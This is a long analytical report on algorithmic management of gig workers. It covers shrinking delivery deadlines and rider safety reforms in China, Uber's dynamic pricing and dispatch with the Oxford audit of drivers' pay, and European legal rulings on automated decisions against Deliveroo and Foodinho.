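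The platforms recorded these faster trips. Renwu reported that riders' own data helped push them to go faster. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) described a vicious cycle in which riders raced to meet a deadline and then got a shorter one.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this feedback loop can work. Riders under threat of a fine try to finish in 90% of the deadline, in case a kitchen or lift is slow. The platform sets the next deadline at 105% of the time it has just observed. A lawful ride takes 34 minutes and the fastest possible ride takes 27. If $D_n$ is the deadline in round $n$ and $T_n$ is the time riders take, then

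$$T_n = \max(0.9\,D_n,\;27), \qquad D_{n+1} = 1.05\,T_n.$$

Until riders reach their physical limit, each round multiplies the deadline by $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$, a fall of 5.5%.

| Round | Deadline (minutes) | Time riders take | Can they obey the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 36.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 37.8 | 34.0 | Yes, just |
| 3 | 35.7 | 32.1 | Not with their usual margin |
| 4 | 33.8 | 30.4 | No |
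| 5 | 31.9 | 28.7 | No |
| 6 | 30.1 | 27.1 | No |
| 7 | 28.5 | 27.0 | No |
| 8 onwards | 28.4 | 27.0 | No |

By round 4, the deadline is shorter than the time a lawful ride takes. It stops falling near 28 minutes only because riders can't go any faster. The platform's records look good throughout because every rider arrives on time.

Suppose the platform changes one rule in round 4 and leaves the others alone. The deadline and riding time then settle as follows.

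| Change | Deadline | Time riders take | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never set a deadline below 34 minutes | 34.0 | 30.6 | No |
| Never set a deadline below 37.8 minutes | 37.8 | 34.0 | Yes |
| Learn only from lawful trips | 35.7 | 32.1 | No |
| End the fines | 35.7 | 34.0 | Yes |

All four changes stop the deadline from falling, but riders still break the law under two of them. A floor of 34 minutes allows just enough time for a lawful ride, but riders who fear a fine want a margin, so the floor has to be $34/0.9 = 37.8$ minutes. Excluding unlawful trips has the same weakness. It also works only if the platform can identify those trips and enough riders keep obeying the law to provide the data.

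Ending the fines works because riders no longer need to leave a margin before the deadline. They take 34 minutes whatever the deadline is, and the next deadline rises to 35.7 minutes. This assumes riders have no other reason to hurry, which is doubtful when platforms pay per order.

The real deadlines probably fell for several reasons. Meituan sent the station manager three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019, which sounds more like executives making a decision than software gradually learning from data. Speed was also a selling point, and restaurants that could choose between two stations preferred the faster one. Better dispatching and more orders per street can shorten trips without anyone breaking the law. Renwu's evidence makes the feedback loop plausible, but it can't separate the loop's effect from these other causes.

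There is better evidence that people in the system knew about the danger. One Meituan station manager showed riders videos of scooter accidents, then told them he knew riding against traffic was unavoidable and asked them to watch the road. Meituan also had a strong reason to keep deliveries fast and cheap. In 2019 it spent 41 billion yuan on riders, about 75% of its food-delivery revenue.

### What the accident figures can support

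The 2017 figures for Shanghai come from Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), and the 2019 figures come from Caixin. Renwu reported the figures for Chengdu. The state broadcaster's report *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (CCTV, 2026) gives the latest figures for Suzhou.

| Place and period | Workers counted | Accidents | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2017 | Parcel and food couriers | 117 | 9 deaths, 134 injuries |
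| Chengdu, 2018 | Food couriers | 196 | 155 deaths and injuries combined |
| Shanghai, January to June 2019 | Parcel and food couriers | 325 | 5 deaths, 324 injuries |
| Suzhou, January to June 2026 | Couriers for instant delivery | Over 6,800 | Not reported |

Police also recorded just under 10,000 traffic violations by riders in Chengdu in 2018 and 2,000 in Guangzhou that September, half of them by Meituan riders. In Suzhou they recorded 65,300 in the first half of 2026, about one for every rider in the city.

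These numbers don't show that deadlines caused the accidents. None gives accidents per order or per kilometre, and the industry was growing quickly. Shanghai's accident rate appears to have risen more than fivefold between 2017 and 2019, yet deaths went from nine in a year to five in six months. The police may have started recording more minor collisions. Suzhou's count is so much larger than the others that it is almost certainly based on a broader definition.

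The evidence linking accidents to shorter deadlines is mainly testimony. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly 100 riders, considered shrinking delivery times the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Wang Haisu of Shanghai's traffic police came to a similar view from handling violations, according to Li's *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (2025). Police and riders have different interests, so their agreement is some evidence for the link.

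Riders hurt in accidents often bore the financial cost too. In July 2019 a van broke the ankle of a Meituan rider whom Renwu calls Shi Shen. He said he had never run a red light. While he was in hospital, the system deleted his account because he wasn't working enough hours. He needed the account to claim on his insurance, for which his station had been deducting premiums from his pay, and a year later he had received nothing. China has since set up an injury scheme that is free for riders and covers anyone hurt while carrying out a platform order. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that the scheme went nationwide in July 2026 and had 34.6 million people enrolled by the end of that month.

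### Extra minutes and new rules

Both companies responded within a day of Renwu's article. Ele.me added a button that let customers give the rider five or ten more minutes, and said it would excuse late deliveries by riders with good records. Many people objected that the company was passing its responsibility to customers. Meituan apologised and promised to give riders an eight-minute buffer, and to extend deadlines or stop taking new orders in dangerous weather.

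In the toy model, adding eight minutes once raises the deadline from 28.4 minutes to 36.4, but after four more rounds it is back to 29. To make the increase last, the platform would have to add the eight minutes to every new prediction. One commenter quoted in Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’* expected riders to use the extra time to take more orders instead of slowing down.

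In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to use a "moderate" one with looser time limits. A month later, the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, a category that includes dispatch software. The rules took effect in March 2022. They require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, though in vague terms, and to file a description of their algorithms in a public registry.

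Meituan had already begun in September 2021 to disclose how it set delivery times, as Caixin reported in *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). Meituan states in its registry entry that its software makes four estimates for each order and displays the longest. Ele.me states in its entry that it does not use the minimum time. An employee at one of the companies told Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

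Choosing the longest of four estimates is like raising the 105% allowance in the toy model. An allowance above about 111% would stop the deadline from falling, since $0.9 \times 1.111$ is roughly 1. But if all four estimates are based on the same hurried trips, they can shrink together, and the longest may still be too short.

### Points in place of fines

Meituan began to remove late fines in 2022, starting with riders attached to stations. *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026) describes what followed. In December 2024 the company started a trial in the city of Quanzhou in which part-time riders lost points for late orders and gained them for punctual ones. This scheme became the *anzhunka*, a "safe and on-time card" modelled on the points system for driving licences. The card replaced fines across the country in 2025.

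Taobao Flash Sale uses a service score, which the business news outlet Yicai explains in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (2026). Part-time riders start with 70 points, gain more for smooth deliveries and earn extra rewards above 75. Riders lose at most two points for a late order.

*算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (甬派, 2026), a news report from Ningbo, gives the only numbers on the effect of ending fines. It reports that in some pilot cities the late rate rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, but it doesn't name the cities or say who measured this. The 0.8% could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase, so if 3% of orders were late before, the new rate could be 3.8% or 3.02%. Meituan has said only that customers' experience and riders' interests stayed broadly stable during its trials.

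If the figures are right, the fines did very little to keep deliveries on time. The figures don't show whether riders became safer. Li reports that violations and accidents fell in Shanghai after Ele.me revised its algorithm there in 2025, but gives no numbers. In July 2026, after the big platforms had dropped fines, China National Radio still found violations fairly common (*江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间*, 2026). Suzhou's 65,300 violations also came after Meituan's nationwide change. Ending fines may have reduced violations, but riders still had reasons to commit them.

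### Stopping the clock at red lights

On 31 July 2026 Meituan and the Suzhou police began adding the time riders spend at red lights to their delivery deadlines, starting at 1,100 junctions. The police send live signal data to Meituan, which compares it with each rider's position to work out how long the rider waited. Since 2022 Meituan had added an average allowance for red lights, whether or not the rider stopped. The new system adds only the time the rider actually waited.

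In the toy model, suppose a lawful ride includes four minutes at red lights and the deadline is 31.9 minutes. A rider who waits at the lights takes 34 minutes, but the deadline moves to 35.9. A rider who runs every light takes 30 minutes, and the deadline stays at 31.9. Both arrive 1.9 minutes early, so running the lights no longer helps a rider avoid being late. It still frees the rider four minutes sooner to take another paid order.

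The credit also applies to every order the rider is carrying, unlike the old extension for slow restaurants. On one trip by Chen Dan, a rider in Suzhou, the first order gained 2 minutes 9 seconds, and the second had gained four minutes by the time she delivered it.

Suzhou's traffic police compared nearly a month under the new system with an equal period before it. Red-light violations by riders in the urban area fell by 27.5%, and accidents involving riders fell by 12.4%. The manager of one Meituan station reported a 20.9% fall in red-light running, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天* (2026).

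The results are encouraging, and the larger drop is in the behaviour the system targets. But the city was also introducing rewards for riders without violations, and publicity alone may make people more careful for a month. Because the service began in only two districts, the police could have compared them with the rest of the city over the same weeks. Even a convincing result would not cover other dangers, since a rider delayed by a kitchen or a locked gate still gains time by speeding or riding the wrong way.

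Riders get the credit only if they have navigation switched on, because without it the software can't tell whether a rider stopped at a junction is waiting to go straight on or turn. Experienced riders who know the streets often leave it off, and Meituan is considering spoken updates for them. Riders first suggested extra time for red lights in 2022, four years before they got it in this form.

Other measures limit working hours. *美团推进算法治理优化* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a technology news report, says that Meituan reminds riders to rest after a total of eight hours with orders in hand and logs them off after 12. Suzhou's rules add a break after four hours of continuous work. The 12-hour limit is a true constraint, but many riders work for several platforms, and a limit that each company counts separately may not stop them from switching apps and continuing to work.

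### Agreements at 18 platforms

Until recently, riders had little say in these rules. Sheehan and Du note that police detained workers who tried to organise strikes independently, even as the government wrote policies to address their complaints. Riders have now begun to negotiate collectively through the official trade unions. In April 2025, Shanghai arranged the first agreement on a platform's algorithms, between Ele.me and representatives of the city's couriers.

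In March 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, together with the labour ministry and two business associations, issued national guidance on how to negotiate over platforms' work rules and algorithms. The federation held 68 meetings to collect workers' complaints. On 26 November it announced that 18 large platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, road freight and parcel delivery had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers.

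The companies agreed to publish their rules for assigning work, setting prices and dividing income. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale committed to ending late fines. The freight platform Huolala promised to reduce its overall commission to about 9%, and the parcel company SF promised to give 30 days' notice of major changes that affect pay. The ride-hailing companies DiDi and T3 wrote the local minimum hourly wage into their agreements, and T3 must answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. The value of the wage clause will depend on whether the hours include waiting between trips.

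The agreements also move decisions about who was at fault from software towards people. European law also requires human review for some platform decisions. Such review could matter a great deal to riders. Under Meituan's older system of random selfie checks, riders had to stop within five minutes and photograph themselves in uniform, and some who lost their accounts were told that nobody could reverse the system's decision.

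Yan Tian, a labour-law scholar at Peking University, told Yicai that industry-wide union negotiations help because the workforce is too large, varied and mobile to organise inside one company. He considers the focus on algorithms the main innovation because platforms use them to manage people. The federation plans a second round of talks in selected cities to extend the terms to local branches and contractors, and a system to monitor compliance.

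### Can points restore the pressure?

Under Meituan's card, riders who are late repeatedly and fall below the required score must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. A suspension can cost a rider far more than a fine. But riders no longer lose money straight away for one late delivery, so a single delay at a kitchen or lift matters less.

The pressure probably depends on how close a rider is to a threshold. Losing two points matters little to a rider with a Taobao Flash Sale score of 90, but it puts a rider with 76 below the level for extra rewards, and that rider may hurry on the next order as much as before. In the toy model, riders with a comfortable score might take the lawful 34 minutes while those near the threshold continued to aim for 90% of the deadline. If the platform learned from both groups, the deadline could still shrink, though more slowly.

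In *为平台取消超时罚款叫好* (2026), Yicai editor Qin Xin'an welcomes the end of fines for late deliveries but points out that punctuality still affects riders' rewards and their priority for new orders. 许赛雅 warns in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度* (2026) that riders will remain under hidden pressure unless platforms explain how they deduct points and when a low score starts to reduce a rider's work.

Riders' accounts are mixed. One told the Ningbo reporters that he no longer panicked at red lights because a few minutes' delay wouldn't cost him money. Another felt calmer but still wanted five to ten more minutes per delivery. A third told China National Radio that platforms still judge each district and station by its on-time rate, and that missing the target can affect riders' income. A station manager with such a target has reason to press riders about lateness even if the app never fines them. Many stations belong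 to contractors that the national agreements do not yet cover.

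## Uber: how fares, pay and trips are set, and how drivers respond

China's delivery platforms put pressure on riders mainly through deadlines, while ride-hailing companies such as Uber, Lyft and DiDi rely more on the price of each trip. Drivers choose their own hours and can turn trips down, so the software has to influence them through the offers it makes.

The companies have published far more about how they match drivers to passengers than about how they set pay. Their engineers are the best source on matching, but the best evidence on Uber's pay comes from records that drivers obtained using data-protection law.

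### Batches and surges

Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and then matches the whole batch at once. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to explain why. At 6 pm a passenger asks for a ride two minutes from driver B and three from driver A. A minute later a second passenger appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If the software has already sent B to the first passenger, the two pick-ups take a total of 12 minutes. If it had waited, it could have sent A to the first and B to the second, for a total of 8. The drawback of waiting is that the first passenger spends that minute not knowing who is coming.

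Matching gets harder when few cars are free, because the nearest one may be far away. Suppose the average ride takes 15 minutes. With five-minute pick-ups a driver can serve three passengers an hour, but with 15-minute pick-ups only two, which leaves even fewer free cars. Researchers call this downward spiral a "wild goose chase".

Surge pricing is one way to stop it. The software temporarily raises fares where requests outnumber drivers, so some passengers wait or travel another way and the rest get a car sooner. If drivers receive part of the increase, surge pricing also attracts more of them to the area. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that higher fares make rides less affordable and may cause some customers to leave permanently.

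### From one price to two

For years a surge raised fares and drivers' pay together. Uber charged British passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, a driver received £15 from a £20 fare, and £22.50 if a surge raised the fare to £30.

Uber broke this link in stages. According to *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a Worker Info Exchange International web page for drivers who may want to join a lawsuit, Uber began fixing fares and pay before each trip in 2020 and varying its British commissions in 2022. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) dates what Uber calls dynamic pricing to February 2023 in London and to that summer in the rest of the country.

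Under dynamic pricing, Uber calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors it has not disclosed. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

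Drivers see their own pay but not the fare, and Uber forbids them from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024 the app began to show drivers Uber's average share over the week, but it still doesn't show the share for any single trip.

### Putting a value on a place

Where a trip ends affects how easily the driver can find the next passenger. Uber, Lyft and DiDi have all built dispatchers that learn to account for this by estimating a value $V(s)$. In Lyft's system, $V(s)$ is the money a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before stopping and another earns $150, the value of being there at that time is the average, $225.

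The dispatcher scores a possible match by its immediate reward plus the change in the driver's value. Leaving out cancellations,

$$\text{score} = r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the trip, $s$ is where the driver is now, $s'$ is where the trip ends and $d$ is how long it takes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later earnings count for less.

Suppose a driver is in a city centre where the value is £80, and two passengers request rides.

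| Trip to | Reward | Discounted value on arrival | Value given up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant suburb | £20 | £55 | £80 | −£5 |
| The railway station | £14 | £78 | £80 | £12 |

The software chooses the station trip, although its reward is £6 lower. The suburban trip would suit a driver in a quiet district valued at £50, for whom it would score £25. If both drivers are equally close to the suburban passenger, the software sends the one from the quiet district and keeps the other in the centre, where more requests are likely.

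The dispatcher then uses the outcome to correct its estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each trip moves the estimate. If it is 0.1, the station trip raises the value of the city centre by £1.20, a tenth of £12, to £81.20. A driver who sits idle earns no reward, so the value falls. The dispatcher's choices also feed back into the values, because they change where drivers are and therefore what the next driver can earn there. Lyft updates its values continuously. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes retraining a neural network every week, partly to keep up with the changes that Uber's own matching causes.

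DiDi's version adds more terms. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) separately weight the fare, the change in location value and a penalty for things such as a long pick-up, then multiply the result by the probability that the trip will be completed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that only the location term accounts for what happens after the current trip. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later DiDi approach in which one model both predicts people's behaviour and chooses the matches.

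These scores count the money a trip brings in and, at DiDi, some of the passenger's inconvenience. They have no explicit term for fuel, wear on the car, or the driver's tiredness or wish to finish near home. A dispatcher that maximises total driver income also does not account for how that income is divided among drivers. One driver earning £100 while another earns nothing counts the same as two earning £50 each.

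The dispatcher's choice can also depend on whether $r$ is the fare or the driver's pay. Under a fixed commission the two rise and fall together, so either leads to the same choice. When fares and pay are set separately, they can favour different trips. Suppose one trip has a fare of £30 and pays the driver £15, while another has a fare of £24 and pays £18. If both trips end in equally good places, a dispatcher that uses fares ranks the first higher, and one that uses pay ranks the second higher. DiDi's published formula uses the fare, but Uber does not specify which its dispatcher uses.

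### Small gains from better matching

Lyft tested its new dispatch method by switching it on and off for everyone in a region. It could not give the method to only half the drivers, because the two halves would have competed for the same passengers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours.

With the new method on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and passenger cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues say drivers gained too, but their results table doesn't include driver pay.

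DiDi and Uber did report driver earnings. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues found that total driver income rose by 1.3% in DiDi's trials. Uber found that driver earnings rose by 0.52% and passenger cancellations fell by 2.2%. It now uses the method in more than 400 cities.

The companies' own staff ran these tests, but switching a method on and off is a strong design, and the gains are believable partly because they are small. For a driver earning £20 an hour, a 0.52% gain is about 10 pence an hour. The trials compared ways of matching, so they can't show what happened to drivers when Uber changed how it set their pay.

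### Auditing Uber from drivers' records

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied that change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request theirs from Uber, and 258 of them contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data arrived in 40 or more files, often without a common trip number, so the researchers had to link many payments to trips by timestamp.

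They also showed early charts to 15 drivers, who helped choose what to measure. One choice was how to count working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger and carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for a trip, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
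|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct the driver's costs, such as fuel and insurance.

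Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it does not. Together, these figures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time travelling to passengers or carrying them before the change, and 53% afterwards. On that rough calculation, longer waits accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay while driving accounted for the rest. In most months since the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

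Drivers may have been working during some of that waiting time, since a driver who stayed logged in to Uber while carrying a passenger for a rival would probably appear in these records as waiting. But that would explain the fall only if drivers had begun to do it more.

### Where Uber's share went

Uber has said its share of fares stayed stable. The audit partly supports this, since the mean share was still 25%, but the distribution changed a great deal. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's share tended to be larger on expensive trips, where drivers also earned less per minute.

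Uber can therefore keep a larger share of total fares even if the average of its per-trip percentages stays the same. If it takes 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £40 fare, it keeps £12.50. If it instead takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the average percentage is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17.

Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's surplus per hour on a trip, which is what remains of the fare after Uber pays the driver, rose by 38%. This isn't profit, since Uber also has to pay for staff, computers and insurance. The comparison begins in January 2020, and the same records show that Uber's commission was 20% until 2021, when it rose to 25%. That rise came before dynamic pricing and alone would have increased the surplus by a quarter on the same fares, so dynamic pricing can't explain all of the 38%. Inflation may also explain some of it, because the surplus figures aren't labelled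 as adjusted for inflation.

The audit also counts a discounted fare at its full price. If Uber offers a £20 trip for £17 and pays the driver £15, the audit records Uber's share as £5, although Uber kept only £2. Uber subtracts such discounts from the share it reports to drivers. The researchers argue that the full price shows what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Using the full price is reasonable for judging the driver's share, but it overstates what Uber earned.

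### Winners, losers and predictability

Binns and colleagues tracked 114 drivers who had records throughout the two years around the change. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07; 93 drivers were worse off and 21 were better off. The researchers describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, which makes sense only if the group's figures are not adjusted for inflation.

The group of 93 drivers and the group of 21 had earned similar amounts before the change. Their earnings then diverged, although the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in hours or experience. The better-paid drivers accepted somewhat more of the trips they were offered, and they received about 76% of the fare on more of their trips.

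Drivers had also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained models on one year's trips to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day, then tried them on another year's trips. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The score was 0.84 for a model trained on 2021 trips and tested on 2022 trips, but −54 for one trained on 2022 trips and tested on 2023 trips.

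Other results from the same test suggest a less complete break. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on trips in 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on trips in 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old experience useless, these older models should have failed too. Uber changed the contents of at least one field in its records in February 2022, which may have distorted models trained on that year. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so the new system also has patterns that a computer with pooled data can learn, though a driver who sees only their own trips would take longer to learn them.

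### Dynamic pricing or too many drivers?

The 258 drivers were not a random sample of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. People who sign up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices are more likely to have had trouble with the company. This could bias the comparison over time as well as the level of pay, because drivers whose earnings have just fallen have more reason to ask for their data. The share of men in the sample was close to official figures for the trade, and the drivers were slightly younger, but similar demographics do not remove this problem.

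The study also has no comparison group of drivers whose pay system stayed the same. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' habits were changing too. Their evidence is strongest on Uber's share of fares, since a fixed commission could not have made that share vary from trip to trip.

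Because waiting matters so much, growth in the number of drivers is a serious rival explanation. Drivers at the Oxford session blamed a recruitment drive for their longer waits, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. If the number of drivers grows faster than the number of passengers, waits will lengthen under any pay formula. Higher fares could also lengthen waits by putting passengers off, in which case dynamic pricing would be partly to blame. Uber could help separate these causes by publishing the date each city changed over and the number of drivers logged in there each hour.

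Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The Guardian quoted Uber as saying that every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage, and that British drivers earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the same period a year earlier. Both claims could be true without contradicting the audit. Total earnings can rise when more people drive, even if each earns less per hour. And if the guarantee covers only the time that Uber counts as work, a driver could spend half a shift waiting without being guaranteed any pay for that time.

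### Figures from a lawsuit

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports estimates that the claimant commissioned from Oxera, an economics consultancy. Oxera put the average loss for affected British drivers at £5,300 a year since 2021, and the fall in their hourly pay at £3.44 after inflation. For affected Dutch drivers it estimated a loss of €7,500 a year since 2022 and a fall of €7.15 an hour.

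The Dutch estimate suggests that the fall in pay was not limited to Britain. But these figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth Capital, a company that funds legal claims, is paying for the case. The British estimate is also not fully independent of the Oxford audit, because closely linked organisations supplied drivers' data for both.

Personnel Today describes an earlier Oxford study of 1,001 London drivers, which used anonymised records supplied by Uber and found that they earned £11 an hour, 80p above the London Living Wage at the time. Three-quarters had a lower total income than the median London worker, yet most valued flexibility more than a fixed salary and hours. The study predates dynamic pricing, so it can't show whether pay fell afterwards, but it does identify flexibility as a benefit that comparisons of hourly pay leave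 out.

### Declining trips and forcing a surge

Drivers put pressure on Uber mainly by refusing trips. If enough of them turn down a poorly paid trip, Uber has to raise the offer or leave the passenger waiting. But a driver who refuses alone may lose the trip to someone else, especially when many drivers are waiting. Some drivers at the Oxford session also suspected that the software sent fewer offers to people who had just declined two. They had no proof, but the suspicion led them to accept trips they didn't want.

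Refusals also give the software information. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay keeps testing what workers will accept. A driver who takes a £12 trip has shown that £12 was enough, and a system that learns from acceptances could offer £11.50 next time. This would resemble the Chinese delivery deadlines, which shrank as riders met them. The Oxford results offer little support for a simple version of the theory, in which accepting more offers leads to lower pay. The drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more offers than the others, though this may be because their offers were better.

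Surge pricing gave drivers a reason to act together. If ten drivers are waiting at an airport for ten passengers, with fares of £20 and a commission of 25%, each driver earns £15 by staying logged in. If they all log off until the software detects a shortage and raises the fare to £30, each earns £22.50 and the passengers pay £100 more in total. The software responds correctly to its data, but the drivers created the shortage. This is gaming by participants, as when the Uber and Lyft drivers in the first study of algorithmic management parked between other cars to avoid requests.

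In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two before flights landed. The physicist Malte Schröder and colleagues later examined fares from 137 locations worldwide and found price patterns consistent with drivers creating shortages this way. The practice is real, but its frequency is uncertain because fares alone can't show whether drivers agreed to log off. It is easiest where drivers wait in one place and can talk to each other. Across a whole city, anyone who stays logged in can take the first expensive trip and spoil the plan.

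Separating pay from fares weakens the tactic, whether or not Uber intended it to. A shortage may still raise the passenger's fare to £30, but the driver's offer need not rise with it. Fixing drivers' pay in advance also removes the incentive to take a longer route, which earned them more when pay depended on time and distance. However, a driver stuck in unexpected traffic may earn no more for the extra time.

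DiDi's dispatcher has a different defence. It replaces each fare with a moving average before learning from it, because temporary price changes would otherwise distort its estimate of a location's value. With nine-tenths of the weight on the old average, one £30 fare in a place that usually brings £20 raises the average only to £21. DiDi's engineers were trying to filter out promotions and ordinary price swings, but the method would also limit how much a manufactured surge could distort the dispatcher's estimates.

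Uber has also temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as deliberately lengthening routes, according to InternetUA's *У Нідерландах Uber оштрафували на €825 мільйонів за порушення прав водіїв* (2026). The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over such automated decisions, and Uber is appealing. Automatic suspension may deter cheating, but software can wrongly flag a detour around roadworks as fraud.

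### An objective without waiting time

The matching software seems to do what Uber wants. In trials, it raised drivers' earnings slightly and reduced cancellations, so faulty dispatch is unlikely to explain the fall in hourly pay.

Uber has not published the objective of the software that sets pay, so that part is harder to judge. A malfunction is unlikely, because Uber has kept the system for years and its chief executive has described targeted offers as the company's direction. Uber may have expected drivers' average share to stay at 75% without foreseeing that the company would take more from expensive trips. But that pattern raises Uber's revenue, and the company can see every fare and payment. More likely, the software is meeting an objective that treats drivers' income mainly as a way to get enough trips accepted. Uber's internal pre-launch tests could show whether the company knew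 what would happen to hourly pay, as Project Soteria's documents did for injuries at Amazon.

Drivers' waiting time is the clearest omission, and neither program fully controls it. Uber's dispatcher learns to avoid sending drivers to places where they will sit idle, but it does not choose how many drivers Uber recruits. An extra driver who waits costs Uber almost nothing and gets passengers a car sooner, but leaves fewer trips for the other drivers.

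On the audit's figures, Uber could bring hourly pay back to £22.20 in two ways. It could raise pay for each hour of driving from about £36 to about £42 and leave waiting times unchanged. Or it could keep that rate at about £36 and have fewer drivers logged in, so that each was busy 62% of the time instead of 53%. Paying for waiting time would give Uber a reason to choose the second. It would probably also lead Uber to limit when people can log in, and many drivers took the job because they could choose their own hours.

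## European law on automated decisions about platform workers

An Uber driver whose account stops working may not know what the company's software found or whether anyone checked it. European courts and regulators have examined automated decisions about platform workers since about 2020, at first under laws written for other purposes. These included discrimination law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Even where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually contest it, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

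### Deliveroo's booking score

In Italy, riders for the food-delivery company Deliveroo booked their work in time slots. Three trade unions challenged the booking system in 2019, and a court in Bologna ruled on it on 31 December 2020. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021) gives the unions' account of the system, in which each rider had a score for reliability and participation. Reliability depended on whether, over 14 days, riders had logged in from the right zone within 15 minutes of the start of their booked sessions. Participation depended on how often they worked at peak times.

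Riders with the best scores could book the coming week's slots from 11:00 on Monday. Others had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, when fewer slots were left. Riders who missed a booked session because of a strike or illness lost points. The software recorded the absence but gave riders no way to enter a reason.

The court found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule applies equally to everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* quotes the central passage, in which the court criticises the system for treating riders who missed a session for trivial reasons the same as those who were striking or ill. The judge also noted that Deliveroo already made allowances for certain injuries and for faults in its own system. Deliveroo could have allowed for other reasons too but chose not to.

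Deliveroo argued that booking was optional and that riders could cancel a booking until it started without losing points. It also said that "Frank", the algorithm the unions blamed, only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the scores. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), an English summary of the case, nevertheless calls Frank discriminatory in its subtitle. Deliveroo had dropped the staggered booking times in November 2020, before the ruling, but the court still ordered it to remedy the effects and pay the unions €50,000.

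### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined it €2.6 million in June 2021. According to Wikilabour (2021), the company had not properly told riders how its system worked and had no safeguards to ensure accurate results. The Garante also told Foodinho to give riders a way to reach a person and contest decisions.

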